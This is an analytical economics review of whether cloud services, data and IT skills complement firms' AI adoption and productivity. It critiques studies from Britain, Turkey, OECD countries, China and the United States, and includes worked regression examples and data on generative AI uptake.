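| Uses cloud services | 2007–2013 | −16.5 points (4.0) |
| Analyses big data | 2007–2019 | −18.2 points (3.4) |
| Uses AI | 2007–2019 | −2.7 points (1.1) |

Firms bought more of the qualifying equipment but no more land or buildings, which did not qualify. They also rented less computing, which suggests that owned computers and cloud services are partly substitutes. The fall was about 10 points for cloud storage and databases, with no clear change for email or office software. This is consistent with substitution, because a firm with a new server needs less rented storage but still needs email.

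DeStefano and colleagues interpret the fall in AI adoption as evidence that cloud services are a key complement to AI. If they are right, a government that subsidises servers may be slowing the spread of AI.

### Why the British result does not isolate the cloud

The AI estimate lacks the main protection that difference-in-differences normally gives. DeStefano and colleagues assumed that no firm used AI in 2007, so each firm's change in AI use depends only on whether it used AI in 2019. If 2% of affected firms and 5% of the others used AI in 2019, the method would give an effect of −3 percentage points, whether the allowance caused the gap or the other firms would have used more AI anyway. The researchers also could not check whether the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, because there was no earlier AI use to compare.

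The second group would probably have used more AI anyway. Its firms invested heavily in 2005 and 2006. Such firms tend to be large, and large firms use AI more. The model includes employment, but because it compares each firm with itself, this adjusts only for changes in a firm's size.

DeStefano and colleagues found that the estimated effect for cloud services fell from 16.5 points to 9.0 when they let adoption rates vary by firm size, and to 12.3 when they let them vary by industry. They report no such check for AI. If the AI estimate shrank in the same proportion as the cloud estimate did with the size adjustment, it would be about 1.5 points, with a rough 95% interval that includes zero.

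The AI comparison also includes very few AI users, about 30 of its 873 firms (3.4%) in 2019. DeStefano and colleagues calculate that AI use in Britain would have been 30% higher without the allowance, but 30 firms are too few to support such a precise figure.

Even if the allowance did reduce AI use, it changed too many other things to show how cloud services affect AI adoption. Affected firms bought more hardware and software but used less cloud services and big data analysis. They also bought more vehicles and other machinery, and installing these may have left managers too little time to try AI. The British survey's questions on big data and AI probably overlapped, so part of the fall in reported AI use could simply reflect the fall in big data analysis.

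The cloud can't account for the whole effect in a typical firm. If the allowance had worked only through the cloud, the effect of using the cloud would be 2.7 ÷ 16.5, or about 16 percentage points. But cloud use had been growing by about six points a year since 2007, so roughly 70% of firms would have had it by 2019. Even if every AI user was also a cloud user, only about 5% of cloud users had AI, so the cloud can't have raised their rate of AI use by 16 points on average. The 16-point figure could be right only if the firms that the allowance kept off the cloud were unusually likely to have used AI, which seems improbable for firms that had invested relatively little.

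Data on workers' pay provide some support and do not have the problem of the missing starting point. DeStefano and colleagues had yearly wages for 1% of British workers, and found that pay in data analysis jobs had followed similar paths at both groups of firms before the ceiling changed. By 2019, it was 1.6% lower at affected firms than it would otherwise have been. Pay for people who build databases and software was an estimated 1.1% lower. That difference is not statistically significant, but it is too close to 1.6% to show that only analysts lost out.

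The study's most useful result for this question may be that affected firms spent much more on hardware and software, but their AI use shows no sign of having risen as a result. More IT spending alone therefore does not seem to lead firms to adopt AI, so a measure of digital capital that adds up all IT spending could be a poor guide to which firms will.

### Fibre along gas pipelines in Turkey

*AI Unbound* (Bilgin and Ottaviano, 2026) compares firms in Turkey as fibre-optic cables spread along the country's natural gas pipelines, using a national survey and administrative records from 2021 to 2024. Planners chose the pipeline routes to distribute energy, so a firm could get a fast connection because of where gas was needed, whatever its own interest in technology.

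Better internet connections significantly increased AI adoption, particularly among small and medium-sized firms and for AI that consists mainly of software. AI was still uncommon in Turkey at the time. According to Daily Sabah, the share of firms using it rose from 2.7% in 2021 to 7.5% in 2025. The OECD study found only a weak link between fast broadband and AI use, but connections may matter more in a country where many firms still lack good ones.

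This is better evidence of cause and effect than any comparison of firms that chose their own technology. But the cause is the connection, which can make AI easier to use whether or not a firm uses the cloud. A new pipeline may also bring cheaper energy, which would help some firms grow and give them more money to spend on AI.

Demir and Grover, in *Do Investments in Digital Infrastructure Improve Employment Outcomes?*, found that the expansion of fibre in Turkey also raised formal employment and wages, especially in jobs that people can do remotely. Demir, Javorcik and Panigrahi (2024), in *Breaking Invisible Barriers*, found that better-connected Turkish firms bought from a wider range of suppliers. A firm with more staff and more suppliers has more schedules and orders for AI to help with, so its AI use could rise even if its data and computing stayed the same.

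Bilgin and Ottaviano also estimate that after the new infrastructure led firms to adopt AI, their workforces shifted towards IT jobs. Part of the link between IT specialists and AI may therefore arise because adopting AI leads firms to hire IT specialists, although the fast connection itself could have created IT work.

A lottery for vouchers could separate these influences. Suppose 4,000 firms apply, and officials randomly give 1,000 of them a voucher for cloud storage that excludes AI tools, 1,000 a course in data skills, 1,000 both and 1,000 neither. Suppose also that 10% of the firms with neither later use AI, compared with 11% of those with only the voucher, 12% of those with only the course and 17% of those with both. The voucher would then add one percentage point without the course and five with it, which would be direct evidence that cloud services and skills reinforce each other.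 But the standard error of that four-point difference would be about 2.1 points, so even a trial of this size could barely distinguish it from chance.

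## Whether AI pays more in firms with digital capital

Even a voucher lottery would show only whether firms start using AI, not whether they gain from it. To measure gains, researchers need the joint returns test described earlier. If cloud services, data and IT staff are complements to AI, then AI should raise output more in firms that have them. Surveys seldom record profits, so most studies measure productivity instead, usually as sales or value added per worker.

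### How the interaction test works

Suppose AI and D each equal 1 if a firm has AI or digital capital, and 0 if it does not. The test is a regression with an interaction term, which multiplies the two:

log(productivity) = a + b × AI + c × D + d × (AI × D) + controls + e

The gain from AI is b in a firm without digital capital and b + d in a firm with it, so d is the extra gain, like the amount calculated earlier from the furniture maker's profits. If b is −0.03 and d is 0.08, AI users are about 3% less productive than similar non-users among firms without digital capital, and about 5% more productive among firms with it.

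Using logarithms makes the test slightly strict. If AI raises output by 5% in every firm, d is zero, but the gain is €6,000 per worker in a firm that produces €120,000 per worker and €5,000 in one that produces €100,000. The two inputs could therefore still be complements in money terms.

Many studies leave out the interaction and only add digital capital as a control. This gives an average gain from AI among firms with equal digital capital, but can't show whether the gain depends on it. The difference matters, as an invented example with 1,000 firms shows:

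| Output per worker (€ thousand) | No AI | AI |
|---|---|---|
| No digital capital | 100 (450 firms) | 93 (50 firms) |
| Digital capital | 120 (350 firms) | 123 (150 firms) |

On average, AI users produce €115,500 per worker and other firms €108,750. If a researcher controls for digital capital, the estimated gain from AI is zero. AI raises output per worker by €3,000 in digital firms and lowers it by €7,000 in the others. These effects cancel out because the regression gives digital firms 2.3 times the weight, as AI use is more evenly split among them. The interaction, which is the difference between the two effects, is €10,000, so AI and digital capital are strong complements. A premium that disappears after adding a control is therefore compatible both with complementarity and with AI having no effect in any firm.

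### The AI premium in ten countries

The OECD study, *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, uses the weaker method. Calvino, Costa and Haerle compared sales per worker at firms of similar size, age and industry, and found that AI users were significantly more productive in ten of 14 countries. The advantage ranged from 7.7% in France to 31% in Belgium. (These percentages are approximations based on differences in logarithms; the exact Belgian figure is 36%.) They found no clear advantage in the other four countries, Britain, Israel, Japan and Switzerland.

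They then added technology intensity, IT specialists, IT training and fast broadband, where the survey covered them. The table gives the AI advantage before and after these additions, in per cent, with standard errors in brackets.

| Country | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 31.0 (5.6) | 20.1 (6.1) |
| Portugal | 19.7 (5.6) | 7.4 (5.6) |
| Canada | 18.2 (6.6) | 5.7 (7.1) |
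| Korea | 17.6 (3.1) | 1.6 (3.5) |
| Estonia | 17.3 (6.5) | 6.4 (8.5) |
| Netherlands | 16.5 (2.2) | 1.4 (2.4) |
| Italy | 15.9 (3.4) | 7.0 (3.3) |
| Denmark | 11.5 (3.1) | 2.4 (4.4) |
| Germany | 7.9 (3.3) | 2.9 (3.8) |
| France | 7.7 (3.4) | 0.4 (3.5) |

With the controls added, the advantage remains significant only in Belgium and Italy. The Dutch estimate is precise enough to show that any remaining advantage is small, at most about 6%, but in Portugal it could be as large as 19%. Adding the controls also shrank the Danish, Estonian and German samples, so part of the change in those countries may come from the different set of firms.

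The simplest explanation is that the productivity premium comes from digital capital rather than AI. Dutch firms with ten points more technology intensity were about 6% more productive, whether or not they used AI, and Portuguese firms were about 13% more productive. Such firms also adopt AI more often, so AI users would tend to be more productive than other firms even if AI had not yet raised their productivity.

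AI could also benefit firms by leading them to invest in digital capital. If the furniture maker installs sensors and trains its staff because it wants to predict breakdowns, the savings are partly a result of the AI project, but the regression counts them as effects of the sensors and the training. Calvino and colleagues measured the controls in the same year as AI use, so they can't separate this case from one where the sensors came first.

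Some technologies still show a premium after the controls are added, though. Firms that analyse big data kept a significant advantage in four of ten countries, or six at a looser threshold, and firms with robots kept one in six of nine. This makes it less likely that the controls simply remove too much. But a premium that remains may not be caused by the technology. Hainsworth found no effect of big data use on productivity when comparing the same British firms over time.

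The surveys may also have ended too early, in 2023, when many of the firms had probably used AI for only a year or two.

### Interactions in Europe

One test compares all four combinations of the two technologies, using a 2020 Eurobarometer survey of 11,429 European firms with up to 250 employees. The outcome is a firm's turnover growth over the previous three years, in four bands from a fall to growth of at least 30%. The table gives the estimates relative to firms with neither technology, on the scale of an ordered probit, which is a probit for ranked outcomes.

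| Technology paired with AI | AI only | Other technology only | Both | Extra gain from having both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet of Things | 0.228 | 0.166 | 0.750 | 0.356 |
| Big data analysis | 0.137 | 0.157 | 0.738 | 0.444 |

The values in the last column are positive for both pairs, as expected if each pair is complementary. The value for big data is statistically significant, but the value for the Internet of Things is significant only at a looser threshold than usual.

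The growth came before the survey, so firms may have bought the technologies with the proceeds. To deal with this, the researchers predicted each firm's technology use from how common the technology was in its industry. That works only if industries with more AI would not have grown faster anyway, and the model distinguishes only between manufacturing and everything else. If software companies grew quickly for other reasons, the model would count that growth as an effect of AI and data. The model also leaves out firms' size and age, and young firms tend to grow faster and start with newer technology. The result fits the idea that data makes AI more valuable, but I would not put much weight on it.

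Calvino and colleagues also summarise a forthcoming Danish study by Frederic Warzynski, which links surveys from 2017 to 2021 with company accounts and employee records. AI use by itself was associated with about 3% more value added. Warzynski then let the contribution of each input differ between AI users and other firms. Technical staff contributed more in firms with AI, as expected if their skills complement AI, but so did all other staff. The result is therefore not specific to IT skills, and AI users may have better employees of every kind.

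### Chinese companies compared with themselves

The OECD premium and the result for small European firms both come from comparing different firms, so lasting differences between those firms, such as in management quality, could explain them.

Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, followed more than 3,000 Chinese listed companies from 2016 to 2022, using an interaction term and comparing each company with itself over time. They measured "readiness", meaning how far AI has spread in the technical fields where a company files patents. Each field scores from 0 to 1, depending on how often its patents also fall into an AI category. A company's readiness is the average score of its fields, weighted by how many patents it has in each. A company can't buy readiness as it buys cloud services, but a high score suggests that usable data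 and methods exist in its fields.

The interaction between AI capability and readiness is positive, and remains so when each company is compared with itself. In fields with no readiness, a one-standard-deviation increase in a company's AI capability was associated with 1.9% lower revenue per employee the next year. In the readiest fields, the loss was 0.2%. The two coefficients, −0.0297 and 0.0272, add up to slightly less than zero, so the loss nearly disappears where readiness is high. These estimates don't support Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that the overall effect of AI there is positive. For total factor productivity, which compares output with all inputs instead of only labour, the sum is more clearly negative and the interaction is significant only at a looser threshold.

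A company's readiness can change because AI spreads in its existing fields or because the company moves into other fields. The interaction was 0.082 for the spread of AI and 0.020 for companies' own moves, and the second estimate was not clearly different from zero. Zeng and colleagues infer that advances outside the company drive the result and that companies in unready fields should wait. But both estimates have standard errors of about 0.027, so the gap between them could be due to chance.

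The measure of AI capability is also very broad. It combines mentions of AI in annual reports, job adverts for people with AI skills, and "AI assets", which include servers, ordinary software and websites. The measure therefore counts some digital capital as AI, and the interaction may partly arise because computers in general benefit firms more in technically advanced fields.

### Early losses in American factories

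If AI disrupts a firm before it helps, a survey taken soon after adoption will show no gain, or even a loss. Economists call this a J-curve because productivity dips and then rises. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for it among about 55,000 manufacturing firms. When they compared each firm with itself over time, AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with a loss of about 2% between 2012 and 2017. Like the British tax study, this comparison assumes that no firm used AI at the start.

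The later gains are less certain. Among firms still operating in 2021, those that had used more AI in 2017 had grown faster in employment, sales and output per worker. But if AI was costly enough to drive some of the weaker users out of business, the survivors would show faster growth even if AI had not helped them. The Danish study found no early dip. Value added per worker grew 3.7% more at early adopters than at other firms over two years. That study covers the whole economy, including IT firms, where AI may need less adjustment than in factories.

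Digital capital can distort a simple comparison between plants that use more AI and plants that use less. In a second American survey, from 2021, plants that used more AI at first appeared to have higher value added. The association turned negative when McElheran and colleagues controlled for size, industry, cloud spending, IT equipment, data analysis, management and other inputs. With all these controls, a one-standard-deviation higher use of AI was associated with 1.3% lower total factor productivity.

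The initial advantage does not seem to arise because the most productive plants were the ones that adopted AI. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that earlier productivity did not predict AI use. Cloud computing and predictive analytics predicted it, but a plant's own IT equipment did not.

The most direct evidence comes from plants that used AI only because their managers did not see a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. McElheran and colleagues used managers' answers about this obstacle as an instrumental variable and estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use cut these plants' total factor productivity by 44%. The plants, about 3% of the sample, were 60% less likely than average to be highly digitised but more likely to spend heavily on the cloud. McElheran and colleagues suggest that the plants had too little good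 data for AI to learn from, which would mean that renting computing power does not make up for poor data.

The estimated loss of 44% is hard to believe, however, because it amounts to about $11 million a year, roughly the whole profit of an average plant. Managers of badly run plants may also be less aware of the expertise they lack, which would make AI look harmful even if it had no effect. McElheran and colleagues checked for this in small-batch workshops and single-plant firms, where the managers' answers did not predict AI use. The answers did not predict productivity there either, which is reassuring, but these plants may differ from the rest in other ways.

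The study does not include an interaction between AI and cloud services or data, so it can't show directly that either one reduces the loss. But the loss was smaller in plants with continuous-flow production, whose machines produce plenty of comparable data. It was much larger in plants at least 25 years old. After adopting AI, these plants gave up some established routines, such as having shop-floor staff review performance figures, and McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of the older plants' loss to this. Routines are part of digital capital in the broad sense, so a firm's existing digital capital can lose value when the firm adopts AI, instead of raising the return on AI.

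### AI skills among managers and IT specialists

Firms also need someone to decide what to use AI for. In *AI Adoption and Firm Performance*, Alekseeva, Giné and colleagues (2020) measured AI use at US listed firms by the share of job adverts that asked for AI skills, such as machine learning. They calculated this share separately for managers, IT specialists and other staff. Their data cover 2010 to 2018 and exclude the information and professional services industries, which mostly produce AI for others. The share of firms that advertised for managers with AI skills rose from 4% to 22%.

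Alekseeva and colleagues found that firms that sought more managers with AI skills grew faster in sales and market value, and invested more in research and equipment. AI skills among IT specialists had no consistent link with any of these outcomes. Both findings held whether the researchers compared changes over the whole period or compared each firm with itself from year to year.

The link between AI and productivity was less consistent. Firms that increased their overall demand for AI skills had larger increases in sales per employee over the whole period, but this link disappeared in the year-to-year comparison, and there was no link with total factor productivity. The firms grew, but they did not clearly produce more from the same inputs.

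Growth could also explain the job adverts. A company that is opening new divisions needs managers for them, and by 2018 it would have been natural to ask candidates for some knowledge of AI. Alekseeva and colleagues did not test whether managers' skills raise the return on a given AI system, which would require an interaction term between skills and AI.

Their result is compatible with the French finding that IT engineers predict AI use, because a firm can get AI running without profiting from it. The furniture maker's two specialists might build a model that predicts breakdowns accurately, but it will save money only if the production manager reschedules repairs when a warning comes in.

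## Whether generative AI weakens the link

Most of the evidence so far concerns AI that firms used before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Much of that AI had to be trained on a firm's own data, like the furniture maker's breakdown model. Generative AI comes ready to use, so digital capital may matter less to firms that start using AI now.

### What a chatbot does without

A supplier trains a chatbot on other people's text and runs it on its own computers, so the furniture maker doesn't need a data warehouse (a central store for all its records), servers or staff who can train a model. Suppose a subscription costs €25 a month per user and an hour of an office worker's time costs €40. The subscription pays for itself if it saves each user about 38 minutes a month, and the firm can cancel it if it doesn't.

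Many people who use chatbots at work are not technical. *How Organizations Use AI*, the study of which companies buy ChatGPT's business version, examined users six months after their employers bought it. At the average company, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11% of weekly users, although the researchers could not classify many users' job titles. In a given week, more than half of users wrote documentation or similar text with the chatbot. Employees can often do this by typing in the facts, without connecting the chatbot to company records.

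*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that American workers sometimes use AI at firms that have not adopted it.

All this suggests a weaker link, but in the Danish surveys, cloud services and digital records predicted the adoption of generative AI at least as well as the adoption of older kinds of AI. This could be because some firms are more interested in technology in general, or because some cloud packages include a chatbot.

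### What it needs to reach company records

Suppose the furniture maker wants a chatbot that tells customers when their tables will arrive. Somebody has to connect it to the sales system and the planning software, and set access rights so that one customer can't read another's invoices. If an order appears twice with different delivery dates, the chatbot may give the wrong one, and the customer won't be able to tell.

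This kind of use needs accurate records, connected systems and IT staff, much as the breakdown model did. Generative AI may also reduce these needs. A chatbot can turn photographs of the mechanics' logbook into text, and a coding tool can write much of the software that connects two systems. The furniture maker might then manage with one IT specialist instead of two. But a photograph won't show that a mechanic entered a repair a week late, and someone must still decide who may see which records.

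If both arguments are right, digital capital should predict what firms do with AI better than it predicts whether they use any. Suppose that 72% of firms with accurate, connected records use some AI and 30% have connected it to their records, while the shares among other firms are 68% and 10%. Researchers who measured only whether firms use AI would find a gap of four percentage points and miss the 20-point gap in connecting it to records.

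### Which companies buy ChatGPT

*How Organizations Use AI*, written entirely by OpenAI employees or paid contractors, matched customers of ChatGPT Enterprise to the accounts of American listed companies. ChatGPT Enterprise is a paid version of ChatGPT that a company manages centrally. The study then tested whether buyers had invested more in three things by 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out.

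The first was selling, general and administrative spending, which covers costs such as office salaries, training and marketing. The researchers treat its accumulated total as a measure of investment in how a company is organised. The other two were research and development (R&D) and capitalised software, meaning software that a company records as an asset. For administrative spending and R&D, they built up each total, or stock, year by year:

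stock this year = (1 − d) × stock last year + spending this year

Here d is the share of the old stock that loses its value each year. They set it at 20% for administrative spending and 15% for R&D. A company that always spends $10 million a year on administration would have a stock of $50 million, because the 20% the stock loses each year equals the $10 million the company adds. For software, they used the value in the company's accounts.

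The table gives the percentage-point difference in the probability of buying ChatGPT Enterprise in the 2024 or 2025 financial year when the stock per employee is about 2.7 times as large (one unit on a logarithmic scale). Standard errors are in brackets. Each estimate comes from a separate model that adjusts for revenue, assets, physical capital, number of employees and industry.

| Stock per employee in 2021 | All companies | Without technology and R&D-heavy industries |
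|---|---|---|
| Administrative spending | 2.0 (0.5) | 1.0 (0.7) |
| R&D | 0.4 (0.1) | 0.3 (0.1) |
| Capitalised software | 0.8 (0.3) | 0.6 (0.6) |

All three stocks predict adoption in the full sample. In the narrower sample, only R&D clearly predicts it, but the other two estimates are too imprecise to show that their links to adoption are weaker there. The real differences in adoption are probably larger than these figures, because the researchers kept only a random sample of the buyers to protect commercial information.

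They describe the link with administrative spending as the strongest, but that ranking depends on the units. R&D stocks can differ enormously between companies because some report no R&D. By these estimates, a company with an R&D stock of $50,000 per employee would be 4.3 percentage points more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise than one with none, while a fourfold difference in administrative stock would add only 2.8 points.

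Administrative spending is also a doubtful measure of how well a company is organised. It includes the salaries of many salespeople, accountants and managers who can use a chatbot every day, so a high stock of this spending may just mean that the company does a lot of office work. Capitalised software is closer to digital capital, but the software model has only 1,076 yearly observations, compared with 5,943 for administrative spending.

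The results also cover only one product, so a company that uses a rival's chatbot, or whose staff use free ones, can count as a non-adopter. Buying a centrally managed system probably takes more planning than letting staff try a chatbot, so earlier investment may matter more for this product than for generative AI in general.

Among buyers, the researchers related use only to revenue, assets, physical capital and number of employees, so they did not test whether any of the three stocks predicts use per employee. The number of employees had the clearest link to use. At a company with twice as many employees, ChatGPT produced about 37% less text per employee. A smaller share of the staff used it each week, but those who did sent about as many messages as users elsewhere. This is consistent with large companies starting with a few departments.

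Companies with more buildings and equipment per employee sent fewer messages per employee, perhaps because more of their staff work in factories or shops. The researchers conclude that more productive companies that buy ChatGPT tend to spread it more widely among their staff, but their estimate (0.006, standard error 0.007) is not clearly different from zero.

### Deep adoption among large American companies

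Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, measured depth of use directly. The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large American listed companies. Yu and colleagues collected the paragraphs about AI in these companies' annual reports from 2016 to 2025 and had a language model score each company's text for each year:

1. no sign that the company currently uses AI
2. exploring AI or preparing for it
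3. AI in particular products or processes
4. AI in full production, with expected savings or revenue
5. AI at the core of the company's strategy and results

The table shows the share of companies with a score of 5, which the study calls deep integration.

| Companies | 2022 (%) | 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.1 | 11.4 |
| Technology | 13.5 | 50.0 |
| Finance | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| All other industries | 1.0 | 5.7 |

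Shallower use spread much further. Outside technology and finance, the share of companies with a score of 2 or 3 rose from 28% to about 65%. A yes/no question would group many of these companies with the 5.7%.

Technology companies' lead fits the idea that deep use still depends on digital capital. Yu and colleagues suggest that large technology companies find deep adoption easier because they already have organised data, computing capacity and experience of running AI. But they did not measure any of these, and the score also seems to rise when a company sells to the AI industry. Amphenol, which makes connectors and cables, went from 1 in 2023 to 5 in 2025, probably because data centres buy its products. The score also depends partly on what a company chooses to write about. Apple scored 1 in all ten years, although its phones have used machine learning for most of that time.

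Companies did not clearly spend more on buildings and equipment, relative to revenue, as their scores rose. Yu and colleagues suggest that most companies rent AI from suppliers and record the cost as an ordinary expense. This supports the argument that companies can now use AI without owning servers. It is weak evidence about data or staff, because spending on them mostly doesn't count as capital spending either.

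Profit data provide tentative evidence that integration is costly. When Yu and colleagues compared each non-technology company with itself over time, its profit margin was 2.7 percentage points lower at a score of 3 than at a score of 1, but 12.6 points higher at a score of 5. They attribute the dip to the costs of preparing data, connecting systems and reorganising work, which come before the gains. However, the dip was smaller and no longer statistically significant when they compared companies with others in the same sector and year. The high margins at a score of 5 come from very few companies, and profitable companies may simply have had more money to spend on AI.

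### When most firms already use AI

*Firm Data on AI* surveyed executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026 and found that 69% of their firms used AI. In three of the countries, this figure gives more weight to firms with more employees. About 41% of firms generated text with language models, and around 30% used machine learning to process data. At least 28% of firms used AI without reporting text generation, so chatbots don't account for all of the adoption.

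Much of the use was light. Among the executives themselves, 28% did not use AI in a typical week, 41% used it for up to an hour, and 7% used it for more than five hours. About 89% said AI had not affected their firm's sales per employee over the past three years.

The survey still found differences between adopters and other firms. In Britain, a firm whose average wage was twice another's was about nine percentage points more likely to use AI, and a firm twice as productive was about four points more likely. Firms whose directors were ten years older on average were about five points less likely to use it. A firm with 500 employees was only about seven points more likely to use AI than one with 60, a smaller difference than older surveys might suggest. These are simple comparisons, but all four characteristics still predicted AI use when the researchers included them in one model with industry.

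None of these characteristics measures digital capital. A firm may pay high wages because it employs IT engineers, or because it employs lawyers or bankers who draft many documents. The survey therefore shows that AI adoption still varies by type of firm, but not whether cloud services, data or IT staff help explain why.

Executives' plans suggest that data may become more important. Text generation was the most common use of AI at the time, but the most common use planned for the next three years was machine learning for processing data. If firms carry out these plans, more of them will need usable records of their own.

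### When almost every firm uses the cloud

As more firms use the cloud, cloud use will become less useful for predicting which firms adopt AI, even if AI depends on the cloud as much as ever. A yes/no variable has a variance of p × (1 − p), where p is the share of firms that answer yes, so the variance is highest, at 0.25, when half of firms say yes and falls to zero when all of them do. Statistics Finland's 2026 figures show how evenly firms are now split between users and non-users of several technologies.

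| Technology | Finnish firms using it (%) | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | 85 | 0.13 |
| Enterprise resource planning software | 63 | 0.23 |
| Customer relationship management software | 59 | 0.24 |
| Data analytics | 51 | 0.25 |
| Business intelligence software | 49 | 0.25 |

Business intelligence software turns a firm's records into reports and charts for its managers.

Variance affects how much of the difference between firms a variable can explain. In a linear probability model with one yes/no predictor,

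R² = gap² × p × (1 − p) ÷ (q × (1 − q))

where q is the share of firms that use AI, and the gap is the difference in AI use between firms with the predictor and firms without it. Suppose that q is 55%, as in Finland, and that no firm can use AI without the cloud. The dependence is then as strong as it could be, but the share of the variation that cloud use explains still collapses:

| Firms using the cloud (%) | Cloud users with AI (%) | Variation in AI use explained (%) |
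|---|---|---|
| 60 | 92 | 81 |
| 85 | 65 | 22 |
| 98 | 56 | 2 |

In the last row, cloud users are still 56 percentage points more likely to use AI than other firms, so the coefficient remains large. Cloud use explains little of the variation in AI use because only 2% of firms lack the cloud. A low R-squared in a future survey would therefore not show that firms no longer need cloud services.

The gap in AI use between cloud users and other firms also becomes harder to measure as more firms use the cloud. Suppose a survey covers 1,000 firms, and about half of each group uses AI. The standard error of the gap is 3.2 percentage points if 500 firms use the cloud and 4.4 points if 850 do. Getting back to 3.2 points would require surveying almost twice as many firms.

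Saturation can also make the coefficient misleading. The last firms without cloud services may be unusual, such as a cleaning company with one computer or a defence supplier that keeps everything offline. The cleaning company would have little use for AI with or without the cloud. If firms like this make up a growing share of those without cloud services, the gap in AI use between cloud users and other firms could widen even if the cloud mattered no more than before.

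AI adoption can also saturate. In Finnish publishing and IT services, 96% of firms use AI, which leaves very little variation for a predictor to explain. Among Finnish firms with at least 100 employees, the share is 83%.

### Measures that would still separate firms

One solution is to ask how widely a firm uses AI instead of whether it uses AI at all. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that nearly 60% of American firms that used AI in at least one business function used it in no more than three. Researchers could test whether firms with better data use AI in more functions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* links wider use to better firm performance, though successful firms may also find it easier to introduce AI in several departments.

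Suppliers' records measure how much firms use AI. Companies that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025 were generating about four times as much text by March 2026. A yes/no survey would have recorded no change at these companies. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports a much larger rise for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. The average organisation that connected its own software to these models used 320 times as much text as a year before.

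Volume is still a poor measure of how deeply firms use AI. A few very large customers can raise an average, and a newer model may write more text to solve the same problem. A firm whose staff use AI to draft long reports could generate more text than one whose AI checks every order in a few words. Researchers could instead survey firms on whether AI can read their records, whether it can change them, and which tasks would stop if it failed.

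Predictors also need more detail. Two firms that both report using data analytics may have very different data. A researcher could pick 100 orders at each firm and check how many show the same delivery date in the sales system and the planning software. If 97 match at one firm and 70 at the other, the first is better prepared for a chatbot that answers customers. To measure how well systems are connected, the researcher could count how many times an employee retypes an order between the customer's enquiry and the final invoice.

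Such checks cost more than a questionnaire, but managers may not know how bad their records are until they try to use them. The checks would also have to be done before the AI project starts, because a firm may correct its records only after it has a chatbot that depends on them.
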